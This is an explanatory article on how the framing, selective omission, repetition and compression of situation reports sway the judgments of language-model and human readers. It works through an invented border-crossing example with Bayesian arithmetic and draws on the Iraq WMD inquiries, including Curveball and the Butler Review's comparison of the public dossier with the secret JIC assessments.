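# How the framing of a situation report shapes the judgments and recommendations of language models

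## What a situation report is and how it can change a reader's conclusion

A situation report, or briefing, is a short document that informs a decision-maker, or a model advising one, about what is happening and what it may mean. Armies, intelligence agencies, aid organizations and companies all use them. *Situation Report (Sitrep)*, a guidance document for the United Nations humanitarian system, describes a concise update on the needs, response and gaps in an emergency, for readers who include governments, donors and aid agencies. Intelligence reports usually go further. *SMARTBOOK* (Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists their contents as an overview of the state of affairs, potential threats, differing perspectives and recommended actions.

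Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write situation reports and also read them to offer forecasts or advice. A model that gives advice often sees only the report. The writer's choices about what to include, in what order and in which words can change the model's answer even when every sentence is true.

Human decision-makers have always had this problem. *AI and Expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a service to which decision-makers delegate observation and interpretation because it can go where they cannot. A minister cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and so cannot easily tell what a report about them has left out. A language model is usually in a worse position because it cannot ask the analyst.

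### From source file to recommendation

The source file is all the evidence behind a report, such as satellite images, intercepted messages, accounts from human sources, news articles and company filings. The writer is whoever turns the source file into a report, and the reader is whoever uses the report to make a judgment. Either can be a person or a language model.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* divides the intelligence process into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. Most of the choices that shape a reader's judgment occur during analysis, so it helps to divide the process instead into collection, selection, summarizing, wording, reading and advice.

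Policymakers set priorities and agencies collect material for the source file to match, so the file may contain nothing about a question nobody thought to ask. The writer then selects what matters to the intended reader, which includes deciding which sources to believe. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by a group of practitioners, points out that collectors often judge sources too, but that finished reports preserve those judgments only sporadically.

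The next step is compression, which means shortening a source file into a report by selecting, merging and rewording its content. The practitioners in The Cipher Brief say that this usually leaves out the alternative hypotheses the analyst entertained, the biases of sources, and the contingencies. Two kinds of loss matter especially. One is the loss of a qualifier, a caveat, comparison or offsetting fact that a reader needs to read a claim correctly. The other is the loss of provenance, the record of where a claim came from and how many independent sources support it. US intelligence agencies have rules against this. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* strongly encourages analysts to include a "source summary statement", an overall assessment of the sourcing.

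Analysts usually express probability in estimative language, such as "likely" or "almost certainly", and rarely give a percentage. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that applies across the US intelligence agencies, defines "unlikely" as 20 to 45 percent, "likely" as 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent. It also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the evidence and logic behind the judgment, and it bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence. A reader who confuses the two could take "we have low confidence that an attack is coming" to mean that an attack is improbable, when the writer meant that the evidence is weak.

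Finally, the reader forms a judgment ("a crossing is unlikely") and turns it into advice ("keep the reserves at home"). Two versions of a report may lead a reader to judge a crossing equally likely but give different advice, for instance because one version describes casualties at length.

Reddy and colleagues built SmartBook, an automated version of this chain that involves many choices. The software groups news summaries from a two-week period into major events and generates a short headline for each, which it uses as a search query to find more articles. It then generates "strategic questions" about the event, which become section headings, and picks out claims in the articles that are relevant to them. A large language model writes a summary from the claims, with links to the sources, and a human analyst edits the draft. A slightly different headline would retrieve different articles,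 and a different question would make different claims relevant, so the software has settled much of what the reader will learn before the analyst opens the draft.

### Where language models sit in the chain

The CIA, like SmartBook, uses models as writers. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further and described the report as written with no human involvement. Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" that will help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. Some of that work is reading rather than writing, as is flagging trends for human analysts to review, another task Ellis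 mentioned.

A model can also be the final reader, receiving a finished report and returning a forecast or a recommendation. Some of these models are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, while others answer immediately.

One language model can write a report and another can read it, so a judgment may be made without any human having read the source. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) study this in finance. One model summarizes a company's quarterly filing or the transcript of a call with investors, and a second model reads the summary and judges whether the outlook is bearish, neutral or bullish. Lee and colleagues warn that in systems with several such steps, information may be lost at each step and the losses may grow.

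### An invented example: six signs at a border

Suppose analysts must judge whether a neighbouring army will cross a border within two weeks. They have listed six signs they would expect to see before a crossing and have checked for each one.

| Sign | What the analysts found |
|---|---|
| Armoured units have moved up to the border | Present |
| Field hospitals have opened near the border | Present |
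| The army has cancelled leave | Present |
| Bridging equipment has reached the border river | Absent |
| The army has called up reservists | Absent |
| Forward fuel depots are full | Absent |

"Absent" here means that somebody looked for the sign and did not find it. A careless report can make this indistinguishable from a gap, where nobody looked. The probability of a crossing depends on how often each sign appears before real crossings and how often it appears when no crossing follows.

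### What a report can change

A writer with this source file can change the reader's conclusion in several ways without writing anything false.

The smallest change is to the wording. "Three of the six signs are present" and "three of the six signs are absent" contain the same information about the border if the reader knows that each sign is either present or absent.

Order and repetition change how prominent facts are without changing the facts themselves. The report can open with the armoured units and leave the empty fuel depots to the last line, or do the reverse. It can mention the armour in the headline, the summary and the body. Repetition is most misleading when the report omits its sources, because three mentions of one satellite photograph can look like three separate observations. Official inquiries later criticized US briefings on Iraq before the 2003 war partly for this kind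 of repetition.

Compressing a report changes more at once. Suppose the source file also recorded that armoured units move up to this border every autumn for an exercise. A writer with room for three sentences might mention the armour and leave out the exercise. The sentence about the armour would still be accurate, but the reader wouldn't learn the detail that makes it less alarming.

Omission removes a particular fact and leaves the rest of the report unchanged. The writer reports the three present signs in full and leaves out the three absent ones. All compression involves some omission, but researchers treat the two separately because an experimenter who removes one known fact knows exactly what the reader was missing, whereas a summary drops, merges and rephrases many things at once.

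Social scientists who study how people respond to political messages draw a broader line through these cases. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, separates effects that come from logically equivalent words from effects that come from stressing some relevant considerations over others. Equivalence framing means stating the same facts in different words:

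- "Three of the six signs are present."
- "Three of the six signs are absent."

Emphasis framing means choosing which true facts a report includes, puts first or repeats:

- "Armoured units have moved up to the border."
- "The army has not called up its reservists."

Equivalence framing can switch between positive and negative wording, but *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) also counts changes of scale, such as giving a figure per day in one version and per year in another. Replacing "likely" with "possible" is not equivalence framing, because it changes the probability the writer expresses.

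Order is harder to classify because changing it alters the prominence of the facts but not the facts themselves. Druckman discusses a similar difficulty in opinion surveys. Americans answered a question about admitting Communist reporters to the United States differently if an interviewer had first asked whether Communist countries should admit American reporters. The question was the same, but Druckman places the case closer to emphasis framing because the earlier question introduced a new consideration, even-handedness.

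### Measuring the effect

In the basic experiment, researchers write two versions of a report that give the same facts but frame them differently, show each version to the model separately, and compare its answers. The main difficulty is making sure that the versions differ only in framing.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) starts from a structured record of each decision, which lists the action under consideration, the benefit, the downside and the uncertain outcome. Fixed templates turn each record into two versions, one giving the chance of success and the other the chance of not succeeding. Software checks that the two percentages add up to 100, and two people read each pair to check that nothing else differs. The model receives each version in a separate query, without seeing the other. It must answer yes, no or uncertain, and rate the risk from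 1 to 5.

However, a model might react to any change in wording, not specifically to the switch from success to failure. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) controls for this with two paraphrases of each scenario that keep the numbers, the options and the gain or loss wording. If answers differ as much between paraphrases as between frames, the frame is probably not the cause.

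Answers also vary by chance, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. The same model can read the same text twice and answer differently, and how often this happens is the noise floor. Zhang and colleagues estimate it by generating three answers to the same version and counting how often they disagree. They then compare every answer to one version with every answer to the other. Lee and colleagues have their second model reread the original, uncompressed source and count how often its judgment changes.

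What they count is the decision flip, a case in which the reader's leading answer differs between two versions of the material. Flips are easy to understand but crude. A model can become much less sure of an answer without abandoning it, and a model that was nearly undecided can flip after a tiny nudge. Lee and colleagues therefore also measure how far the whole set of probabilities moves. They average three readings of each text to get a probability for each possible answer *v*, and then compute the total variation distance between the source (*s*) and the compressed text (*c*):

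$$d(p_c, p_s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}|p_c(v) - p_s(v)|$$

The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two texts lead to answers with no overlap at all.

Subtracting the noise floor from the observed flip rate gives an estimate of the share of answers that the report itself changed. The estimate is inexact because a random change can hide a real one or coincide with it. The noise floor has to be measured with the same model, the same questions, and the same number of readings per answer. An average of three readings varies less than a single reading, so a floor based on single readings would make an effect measured on averages look too small.

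### When a changed answer is an error

Suppose a model calls a crossing likely after reading that three of the six signs are present, but unlikely after reading that three of the six are absent. Both descriptions give the same evidence, so at least one answer is wrong. The corresponding standard for preferences, which Druckman calls invariance, is that they should not depend on arbitrary features of how someone describes the choice.

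The comparison does not show which answer is wrong, though, and a model that passes the test may be wrong both times. Zhang and colleagues say of their own work that a model can give stable but inappropriate advice. They add that some variation may be justified if a question does not specify the user's preferences or circumstances.

A further objection is that wordings that state the same facts may differ as evidence. Brugman, drawing on work by the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, observes that a speaker's choice of words can reveal what the speaker thinks. An analyst who writes "three signs are present" may be more worried than one who writes "three signs are absent", and a reader could reasonably infer this. In an experiment, a template picks the wording, so it doesn't reveal an analyst's view, but the model may have no way to detect that. This seems a fair defence of a small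 shift in probability, but it is a much weaker defence of a reversal, since the reader already has all six findings and the writer's level of worry adds little to them.

With emphasis framing, a changed answer doesn't prove an error. A reader who learns of only the three signs that are present has different evidence from a reader who learns of all six, so they may both be reasoning well when they disagree. To test for error, researchers need an outside standard, such as the probability that the stated facts support, the judgment that the full source file supports, or the actual outcome.

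Lee and colleagues use the source file as their standard, so they treat a flip as a sign that information was lost along the chain. The second model may have drawn a sensible conclusion from a bad summary, in which case the fault is entirely the writer's. The standard is imperfect, because the judgment from the full source also comes from a model and may be wrong. A reader can sometimes notice that a report is selective. For example, a model that knows the analysts watch six signs but receives a report on only three has some reason to ask about the other three.

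## What a careful reader should infer from a selective report

A reader can calculate how far the gaps in a report should change their judgment by using Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief based on evidence.

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it won't. A 10 percent chance of a crossing means odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. For a crossing *C* and evidence *E*, the rule is:

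$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\text{not }C\mid E)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not }C)}$$

The left side is the odds after the reader sees the evidence. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a crossing is coming than if it isn't. Dividing the final odds by one plus the odds gives a probability, so odds of 3 mean a probability of 3/4, or 75 percent.

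Language models do not always reason this way. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that true evidence raised the confidence of two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but conflicting evidence did not reliably lower it.

### The border example in numbers

Suppose that a crossing happens in 10 percent of two-week periods like this one. Each of the six signs appears with probability 0.75 if a crossing is coming and 0.25 if it is not. A present sign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25, which is 3, and an absent sign has a ratio of 0.25/0.75, which is 1/3. If the signs are independent of one another, apart from their shared link to a crossing, the ratios multiply. For the full source file, with three signs present and three absent, the result is:

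$$\frac{1}{9}\times 3^3\times\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^3=\frac{1}{9}$$

A reader who has seen the whole file should still put the chance of a crossing at 10 percent, because the three absent signs exactly cancel the three present ones.

Equivalence framing should not change what a careful reader infers. If the reader knows that the analysts checked six signs, "three are present" and "three are absent" describe the same findings. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of those findings if a crossing is coming divided by their probability if it isn't, is therefore the same for both sentences. The economist Paul Milgrom proved the general point in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). He calls two signals equivalent when they have the same likelihood ratios, and shows that equivalent signals lead a reader to the same beliefs, whatever the reader believed before. Without further assumptions,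 Milgrom writes, "the form that a signal takes is theoretically irrelevant" to how much it can convey.

One objection is that a writer's choice of words can itself be evidence. A reader can include that evidence in Bayes' rule as another likelihood ratio. The ratio is exactly 1 if the report gives every finding the writer had. Even if the writer knows more, the ratio would have to be 9 to move a reader from 10 percent to 50 percent, which is as much evidence as finding two more signs present would provide.

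### What three alarming signs are worth

Suppose the report lists only the armoured units, the field hospitals and the cancelled leave. A reader who takes this as everything the analysts found will multiply 1/9 by 27 to get odds of 3, or a 75 percent chance of a crossing. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) calls this the "naive belief", meaning what a reader would believe if the sender had disclosed the result of every experiment.

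A careful reader treats the report itself as the evidence and considers how probable it was that this writer would send it. The answer depends on how the writer chooses what to include:

| What the reader knows about the writer | What the report implies | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analysts checked only these three signs | Three present, the rest unknown | 27 | 75% |
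| The writer lists every present sign, but the analysts had only an even chance of checking each one | Three present, the rest absent or unchecked | 9.8 | 52% |
| The writer has room for three signs and picks alarming ones | At least three present | 5.7 | 39% |
| The analysts checked all six and the writer lists every present sign | Three present, three absent | 1 | 10% |
| The writer must list three signs and picks reassuring ones where possible | All six present | 729 | 99% |

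The 39 percent takes the most work. A writer with room for three signs who prefers alarming ones can send this kind of report whenever at least three of the six are present. If a crossing is coming, the chance of finding none, one or two present signs is (1 + 18 + 135)/4096, or about 4 percent, which leaves 96 percent for three or more. If no crossing is coming, the chance of three or more is 694/4096, or about 17 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

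$$\frac{3942/4096}{694/4096}\approx 5.7$$

Multiplying by 1/9 gives odds of about 0.63, or a probability of 39 percent. This assumes that a writer who finds more than three signs present picks three at random to report. If the writer instead works down a fixed list that starts with armour, hospitals and leave, and reports the first three that are present, the report would be the same whatever the other signs showed. The reader would then learn nothing about the other signs, and 75 percent would be correct.

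A reader who knows that the report lists every sign present can infer that the three unlisted signs are absent. Finding exactly three of the six signs is equally probable with or without a crossing (540/4096, or 13 percent), so the reader's estimate of the probability of a crossing stays at 10 percent.

The 52 percent figure takes into account the signs that the report does not mention. For each one, either the analysts didn't check it, which has a probability of 0.5, or they checked and found it absent. The chance of no mention is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 if a crossing is coming, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 if not. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of about 0.71 for each unmentioned sign, which is weaker evidence against a crossing than a confirmed absence. Three unmentioned signs reduce the combined ratio from 27 to 9.8.

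In the last row, a writer who prefers to reassure has listed only alarming signs. That writer would have mentioned an absent sign if there had been one, so all six signs must be present.

The number of signs the analysts watched matters as much as the writer's motives. With twenty signs and the same probabilities, a writer would find at least three alarming ones 91 percent of the time even when no crossing was coming. Three alarming signs would then raise the chance of a crossing only from 10 to 11 percent. Reports seldom include the number of signs watched. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models this problem with a sender who can drop any part of a dataset and a receiver who doesn't know how much data the sender started with.

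So a truthful list of three signs can justify any figure from 10 to 99 percent, and the reader can't determine which is right from the list alone. It is therefore hard to fault a model's answer to a selective report unless the prompt also explains how the writer chose the signs.

### When silence is informative

Economists have studied the same problem with sellers in place of analysts. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", a buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. Since buyers reason this way, a seller gains nothing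 by withholding the number.

Milgrom reaches the same result by an argument about averages. A salesman can always disclose everything, so no salesman will choose a report that leads the buyer to underestimate the product. But a buyer who reasons correctly must be right on average, so if the buyer's estimates are never too low, they can never be too high either. Every report therefore reveals all that matters to the buyer's decision.

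The reader in the border example who stays at 10 percent relies on the same logic, which also works in ordinary offices with a standing rule about what to report. *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval* (Huber, 1986), a review for the US Army, gives the example of "out-of-stock" reports. If a warehouse must file one whenever an item runs out, a manager can infer from a day without a report that nothing ran out.

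The result depends on strong conditions, most of which Grossman and Milgrom state openly:

- The sender cannot lie, and the receiver can check the claims later at little cost.
- Disclosure is cheap. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight with a doctor's contribution to research on ulcers, which a patient might need years of medical training to appreciate.
- The receiver knows what the sender knew. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
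- The receiver knows which way the sender leans. A seller always wants the buyer to think well of the product.

Situation reports often fail the third condition. A report that doesn't mention reservists may mean that analysts checked and found no call-up, that nobody checked, or that the writer ran out of space. A reader who wrongly assumes that somebody checked makes the opposite error, estimating 10 percent when the correct figure is 75 percent. The fourth condition is also doubtful. An analyst may want to raise an alarm, avoid blame for a false one, or just inform, and a reader who doesn't know which can't tell what conclusion the omission supports.

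Lack of space weakens the result even when the reader knows the writer's motives. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's observations. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If analysts graded each border sign from 0 to 10, and a writer known to favour alarming signs reported grades of 9, 8 and 7, the reader could infer that the other three were 7 or lower. But those three could all be 7 or all be 0. The reader would learn more from a line stating how many signs the analysts checked and how many they found than from suspecting the writer.

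### Counting one source several times

Repetition can mislead even a reader who has every relevant fact. Imagine that one informant says that a crossing is coming, and that such a statement has a likelihood ratio of 3. Starting from 10 percent, the reader should move to odds of 3/9, which is 25 percent. Now imagine that the statement reaches the reader through four agencies, each of which has rewritten it and none of which names the informant. A reader who takes these for four independent reports will calculate:

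$$\frac{1}{9}\times 3^4=9$$

Odds of 9 mean 90 percent. Nothing has happened at the border to justify the difference between 25 and 90.

The correct calculation for two reports, *R*₁ and *R*₂, uses a second likelihood ratio that takes the first report as given:

$$\frac{P(R_1\mid C)}{P(R_1\mid \text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(R_2\mid R_1,C)}{P(R_2\mid R_1,\text{not }C)}$$

If the second agency copies whatever the first one writes, its report will follow the first whether or not a crossing is coming. The second ratio is then 1, and the copy adds nothing. Reports that are only partly independent add something, but less than fully independent ones would. For example, having two analysts study the same satellite photograph separately gives some protection against one of them misreading it, but none against the photograph being of the wrong river.

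Signs can overlap, just as sources can. If the army's autumn exercise brings tanks, field hospitals and a ban on leave all at once, these three signs are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and the ratio of 27 is much too high. Knowing where each sign was reported from would not reveal this, since three different sources may have observed them. The reader has to know something about how armies hold exercises.

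People make a similar mistake with expressions of probability. *How to communicate uncertainty*, a guide from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, warns that some people who hear "likely" from several sources wrongly take it to mean "very likely". This is certainly a mistake when the sources rely on the same evidence, but a careful reader may be right to become more confident when they don't. The reader cannot tell which is the case without knowing where the evidence came from.

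### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

A writer can also pass on a conclusion and leave out the evidence. March and Simon (1993) call this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations*, first published in 1958. It happens when people in an organization draw inferences from evidence and communicate the inferences instead of the evidence. An analyst might weigh six conflicting signs but tell a minister only that "a crossing is unlikely", so the minister cannot see where the remaining doubt lies.

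This does little harm if the analyst reasoned well and nothing changes afterwards. It becomes a problem when the reader needs to revise the conclusion. Suppose the armoured units turn out to be there for the annual exercise and have no bearing on a crossing. A reader with the full file can take them out, leaving two present signs and three absent ones. The odds fall to 1/27, a probability of a little under 4 percent. A reader who has only the analyst's conclusion cannot make this correction without knowing whether the analyst counted the armour and how much weight the analyst gave it.

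Combining conclusions is harder still. If two analysts both start from a 10 percent probability of a crossing, have entirely separate evidence, and both arrive at 30 percent, each would write "unlikely" under the ODNI's scale. But each moved from odds of 1/9 to 3/7, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. Combining their evidence raises the odds to about 1.65, or 62 percent, which is "likely" on the same scale. A reader, human or machine, who sees only that two analysts think a crossing unlikely will probably be reassured, even though their combined evidence makes a crossing likely.

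Long chains of command add ordinary distortion to messages. In a chapter they wrote together, Huber and Richard Daft distinguish summarizing, which shortens a message but keeps its meaning, from modification, which changes the meaning. They find that modification becomes more likely as the organizational distance between source and receiver grows, and they retell a story from the Vietnam War. A US division ordered that "on no occasion must hamlets be burned down." The brigade told the battalion not to burn any hamlets unless it was absolutely convinced that the Viet Cong were in them. The battalion told the company to burn the hamlet if it thought any Viet Cong were there, and the company commander ordered it burned. The brigade had added an exception to the ban, and the battalion had turned that exception into the instruction. This is one anecdote, about orders rather than evidence, but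 it shows how a chain can reverse a message in small steps.

### What compression can and cannot do

If a writer works only from the source file, compression cannot add information about what will happen. Once a reader knows everything in the file, the summary depends on nothing else that has any connection to the outcome. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality:

$$I(Y;S)\le I(Y;F)$$

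Here *Y* is the outcome, *F* the file and *S* the summary, and *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality describes averages, so a summary may still lead to a better answer in a particular case, for instance by leaving out a false report. It also doesn't apply when the writer adds knowledge that isn't in the file, such as the fact that this army holds an exercise every autumn.

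A summary can leave out details without losing anything useful. Statisticians call a summary sufficient if it preserves everything in the data that bears on the question. In the border example, "the analysts checked six signs and found three" is sufficient because all six signs carry the same weight, so which three are present makes no difference to the chance of a crossing. Milgrom shows that a single number is sufficient whenever any two possible signals are either equivalent or one is clearly more favourable than the other.

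But whether a summary is enough depends on what the reader wants to know. If the bridging equipment were much stronger evidence than the cancelled leave, a count would no longer be enough. It would also be too little for a general who accepted the 10 percent figure but needed to know where the tanks were to decide where to put the reserves. A writer who summarizes a file must therefore guess what the reader will ask, and a reader with a new question may need the original.

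Despite these losses, a summary can help readers because their attention is limited. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, March's co-author, who wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The data processing inequality assumes a reader who uses the whole file perfectly, and few do. A hurried reader who stops after the first three lines of the border file will see armour, hospitals and cancelled leave, and may settle on 75 percent. The one-line count would have given the same reader the correct 10 percent, even though it contains no more information than the file.

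Organizations also compress information because people cannot process everything they receive. Huber and Daft describe companies and agencies replacing large sets of numbers with an average, and long reports with their conclusions. They also suggest that overloaded senders distort messages more, so summaries can be less accurate when people are too overloaded to read the full reports.

In principle, a summary helps when the writer loses less by shortening the file than the reader would have lost by struggling through it. A language model that can read the whole file in seconds may lose little by doing so, but it won't necessarily give each fact in a long input its proper weight. Whether a summary helps therefore depends on the reader, the writer and the question. If the summary links to the source file, the reader can at least go back to it when the question changes.

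## What official inquiries found about intelligence briefings

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two official inquiries compared finished intelligence reports with their source files, a comparison that readers of such reports can rarely make. Before the war, American and British agencies had judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was pursuing nuclear ones. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found that almost all of this was wrong.

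The American inquiry was the WMD Commission, appointed by President George W. Bush. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) blamed poor collection, errors of analysis, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. The commission found undisclosed assumptions in two kinds of document, the President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Estimate. The brief is a set of short articles for the president and a few senior officials. An estimate is a long paper that sets out the agencies' joint judgment. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq ran to 90 pages.

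### The President's Daily Brief

The commission saw only a limited selection of the Daily Brief's articles on Iraq. It judged them "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the Estimate, although the intelligence in them was not markedly different. Readers of the two documents could therefore form different views of Iraq from much the same intelligence. One senior intelligence officer told the commission that policymakers were sometimes surprised when a longer paper gave a different picture from the Daily Brief.

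Part of the difference lay in the headlines, which were sometimes more alarming than the articles under them. A short article has little room for caveats, and a headline has almost none. The commission also suspected that the writers were "selling" intelligence to keep their most important reader interested. It suggested replacing the headlines with labels of two or three words, such as "North Korea-Nuclear", which identify the subject without stating a conclusion.

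A less obvious cause of the repetition was the way officials' questions were answered. When an official asks a question about an article, the answer usually goes out in the same format as the article. One official who is intensely interested in a subject can therefore prompt a series of articles, and colleagues who never asked the questions may take the number of articles as a sign of the subject's importance. The commission described a "drumbeat of repetition" that suggested many corroborating reports when there were very few sources. A reader who mistakes the repetition for corroboration makes the same counting error that raised the estimate in the border example from 25 to 90 percent.

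The articles often gave no sign of the uncertainty behind a judgment. They labelled some contrary information a "cover story" without justification. In some cases, senior officials received intelligence suggesting that Iraq had weapons programmes but never received the later information that cast doubt on it.

### One defector and a hundred reports

An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile facilities. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency that collected information from human sources. That branch saw itself as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts had no direct access to him, so they could check only whether his account was technically plausible and consistent with what they already knew.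 They thought it was, and nobody properly vetted him.

Readers of the Estimate could not have known this. The Estimate attributed its judgment about mobile facilities to multiple sources, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the subject and two other sources had supplied one each. The Estimate also called Curveball "credible", apparently in the sense that his reports were technically plausible. The WMD Commission pointed out that an ordinary reader would take the word as a judgment of his general reliability.

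The same assumption misled people inside the CIA. One division chief recalled a lunch in autumn 2002 where a representative of the foreign service warned that Curveball might be a fabricator. The chief passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", assuming other sources supported the case. CIA officers argued heatedly about Curveball that December. The commission found that their criticism apparently became less pointed in writing and as it moved up the chain of command. This is much what March and Simon's account of uncertainty absorption would predict. The commission found no evidence that CIA leaders told Secretary of State Colin Powell of the doubts before he addressed the United Nations in February 2003, although Powell and his staff had spent days trying to remove dubious material from the speech.

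A second defector, linked to an opposition group called the Iraqi National Congress, had described mobile facilities. In May 2002 the Defense HUMINT Service issued a notice declaring him a fabricator, but it did not recall his reports or attach the notice to them. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognize which reports were his, which was not always obvious from the text. Within months his claims were back in finished intelligence, and they reached the Estimate and Powell's speech. An official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech but didn't realize that the passage under discussion came from this source.

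The Defense HUMINT Service later began reissuing such reports with the notice attached. But in 2005 the agencies still had no system for tracing which finished papers and briefings had relied on a given source, so they couldn't reliably correct them.

### Agreement that concealed a disagreement

The Estimate had its own faults. The commission thought the document's length made the evidence look abundant and encouraged busy officials to read only the Key Judgments at the front, which had fewer caveats than the text. Officials normally write the secret Estimate first and derive a public version from it. This time they had already begun a public paper, and when they tried to make the two consistent, caveats such as "we assess" dropped out of the Key Judgments.

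A more serious problem was that the phrase "most agencies believe" hid a disagreement about the evidence. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme based on its purchases of aluminium tubes, which they believed were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. They would not have reached that judgment without the tubes. The Department of Energy, which had more expertise in nuclear technology, thought the tubes were for something else but that Iraq's other activities were enough to support the conclusion.

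The two sides agreed that the programme had restarted, but each rejected the main evidence the other relied on. A reader who saw only their shared conclusion would think that the agencies had strengthened one another's case. Someone who trusted the Department of Energy about the tubes and the CIA about everything else would have had no reason to conclude that the programme had restarted.

### The British dossier

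The British inquiry allows a closer comparison, because it printed secret assessments beside the public text based on them. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review after the committee's chairman, Lord Butler, examined a dossier on Iraq's weapons that the government published on 24 September 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which normally writes secret assessments for ministers and officials, wrote the dossier.

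| Subject | Secret JIC assessment | Public dossier |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the intelligence | "sporadic and patchy" | "a fuller picture of Iraqi plans and capabilities" |
| Nuclear weapons | A programme continues, "although there is very little intelligence" | "Iraq continues to work on developing nuclear weapons" |
| Nerve agents | Production of sarin and VX would depend heavily on hidden stocks of ingredients | Iraq has the capability to produce them |
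| Readiness | Munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing within 20-45 minutes" | Some weapons are "deployable within 45 minutes of an order to use them" |

In the dossier, the government admitted that intelligence "cannot tell us about everything", but also explained that the need to protect sources limited the detail it could give. Butler's committee thought that this might have led readers to imagine fuller and firmer evidence than the government had. Buyers in Grossman's example of the apple seller assume that an unlabelled box is empty, whereas the government's explanation gave readers of the dossier a reason to assume that undisclosed evidence existed.

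The JIC wrote its assessment of 9 September for military planners, who need to consider what an enemy might do even when the evidence is thin. When the dossier's drafters adapted its judgments for the public, they shortened them, ran points together and dropped most of the caveats. The secret papers made this easier because their Key Judgements left out warnings that appeared further down. An experienced official would have read on and found those warnings, but the public had only the dossier.

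The 45-minute claim came from a vague report that units could move chemical or biological munitions into place in 20 minutes on average and 45 at most. The JIC's staff did not know which munitions the report meant, but judged that they were battlefield weapons, for which such times are normal. Neither the assessment nor the dossier included that judgment. Some newspapers took the claim to cover ballistic missiles, for which such times would have been far more surprising. One witness suggested that the staff should have written that a source "has claimed" this and that the type of weapon was unclear. The Secret Intelligence Service later doubted a link in the chain that had passed it the report.

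The Committee of Privy Counsellors found no deliberate distortion and credited officials with strenuous efforts to keep every statement within the JIC's judgments. It concluded that the dossier's judgments were as strong as the intelligence could support, but no stronger. The case is useful for studying compression because checking each sentence against the assessments would have found little wrong, yet the public was not told that the evidence was thin. A later British inquiry under Sir John Chilcot was harsher about the intelligence services and their relationship with the government, according to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq War*.

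Butler's committee found a similar loss over a longer period. The JIC sometimes chose worst-case estimates and usually labelled them as such, but later assessments tended to repeat the estimates without the label. When Iraq then declared fewer weapons than the worst case implied, the shortfall looked like further evidence of deceit.

### Whether better briefings would have changed the conclusion

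Leaders might have reached the same conclusion from a more careful briefing. The WMD Commission thought the error about biological weapons came "first and foremost" from strong assumptions about Iraq's intentions. Iraq had used chemical weapons and had obstructed inspectors for years, and the agencies had underestimated its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Many analysts told the commission that they couldn't see how the evidence could have led them to a different conclusion. The political scientist Robert Jervis took a similar view of the failure. Even Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, later wrote that his "gut feelings" before the war had been that Iraq still had prohibited items.

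Bayes' rule shows why the starting belief matters. Suppose an official puts the chance that Iraq has biological weapons at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, and treats Curveball's testimony as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92 percent. If the official then learns that Curveball was lying and ignores everything he said, the estimate falls back only to 80 percent. An honest account of this source would have made the official less certain, but the official would still have believed that Iraq probably had biological weapons.

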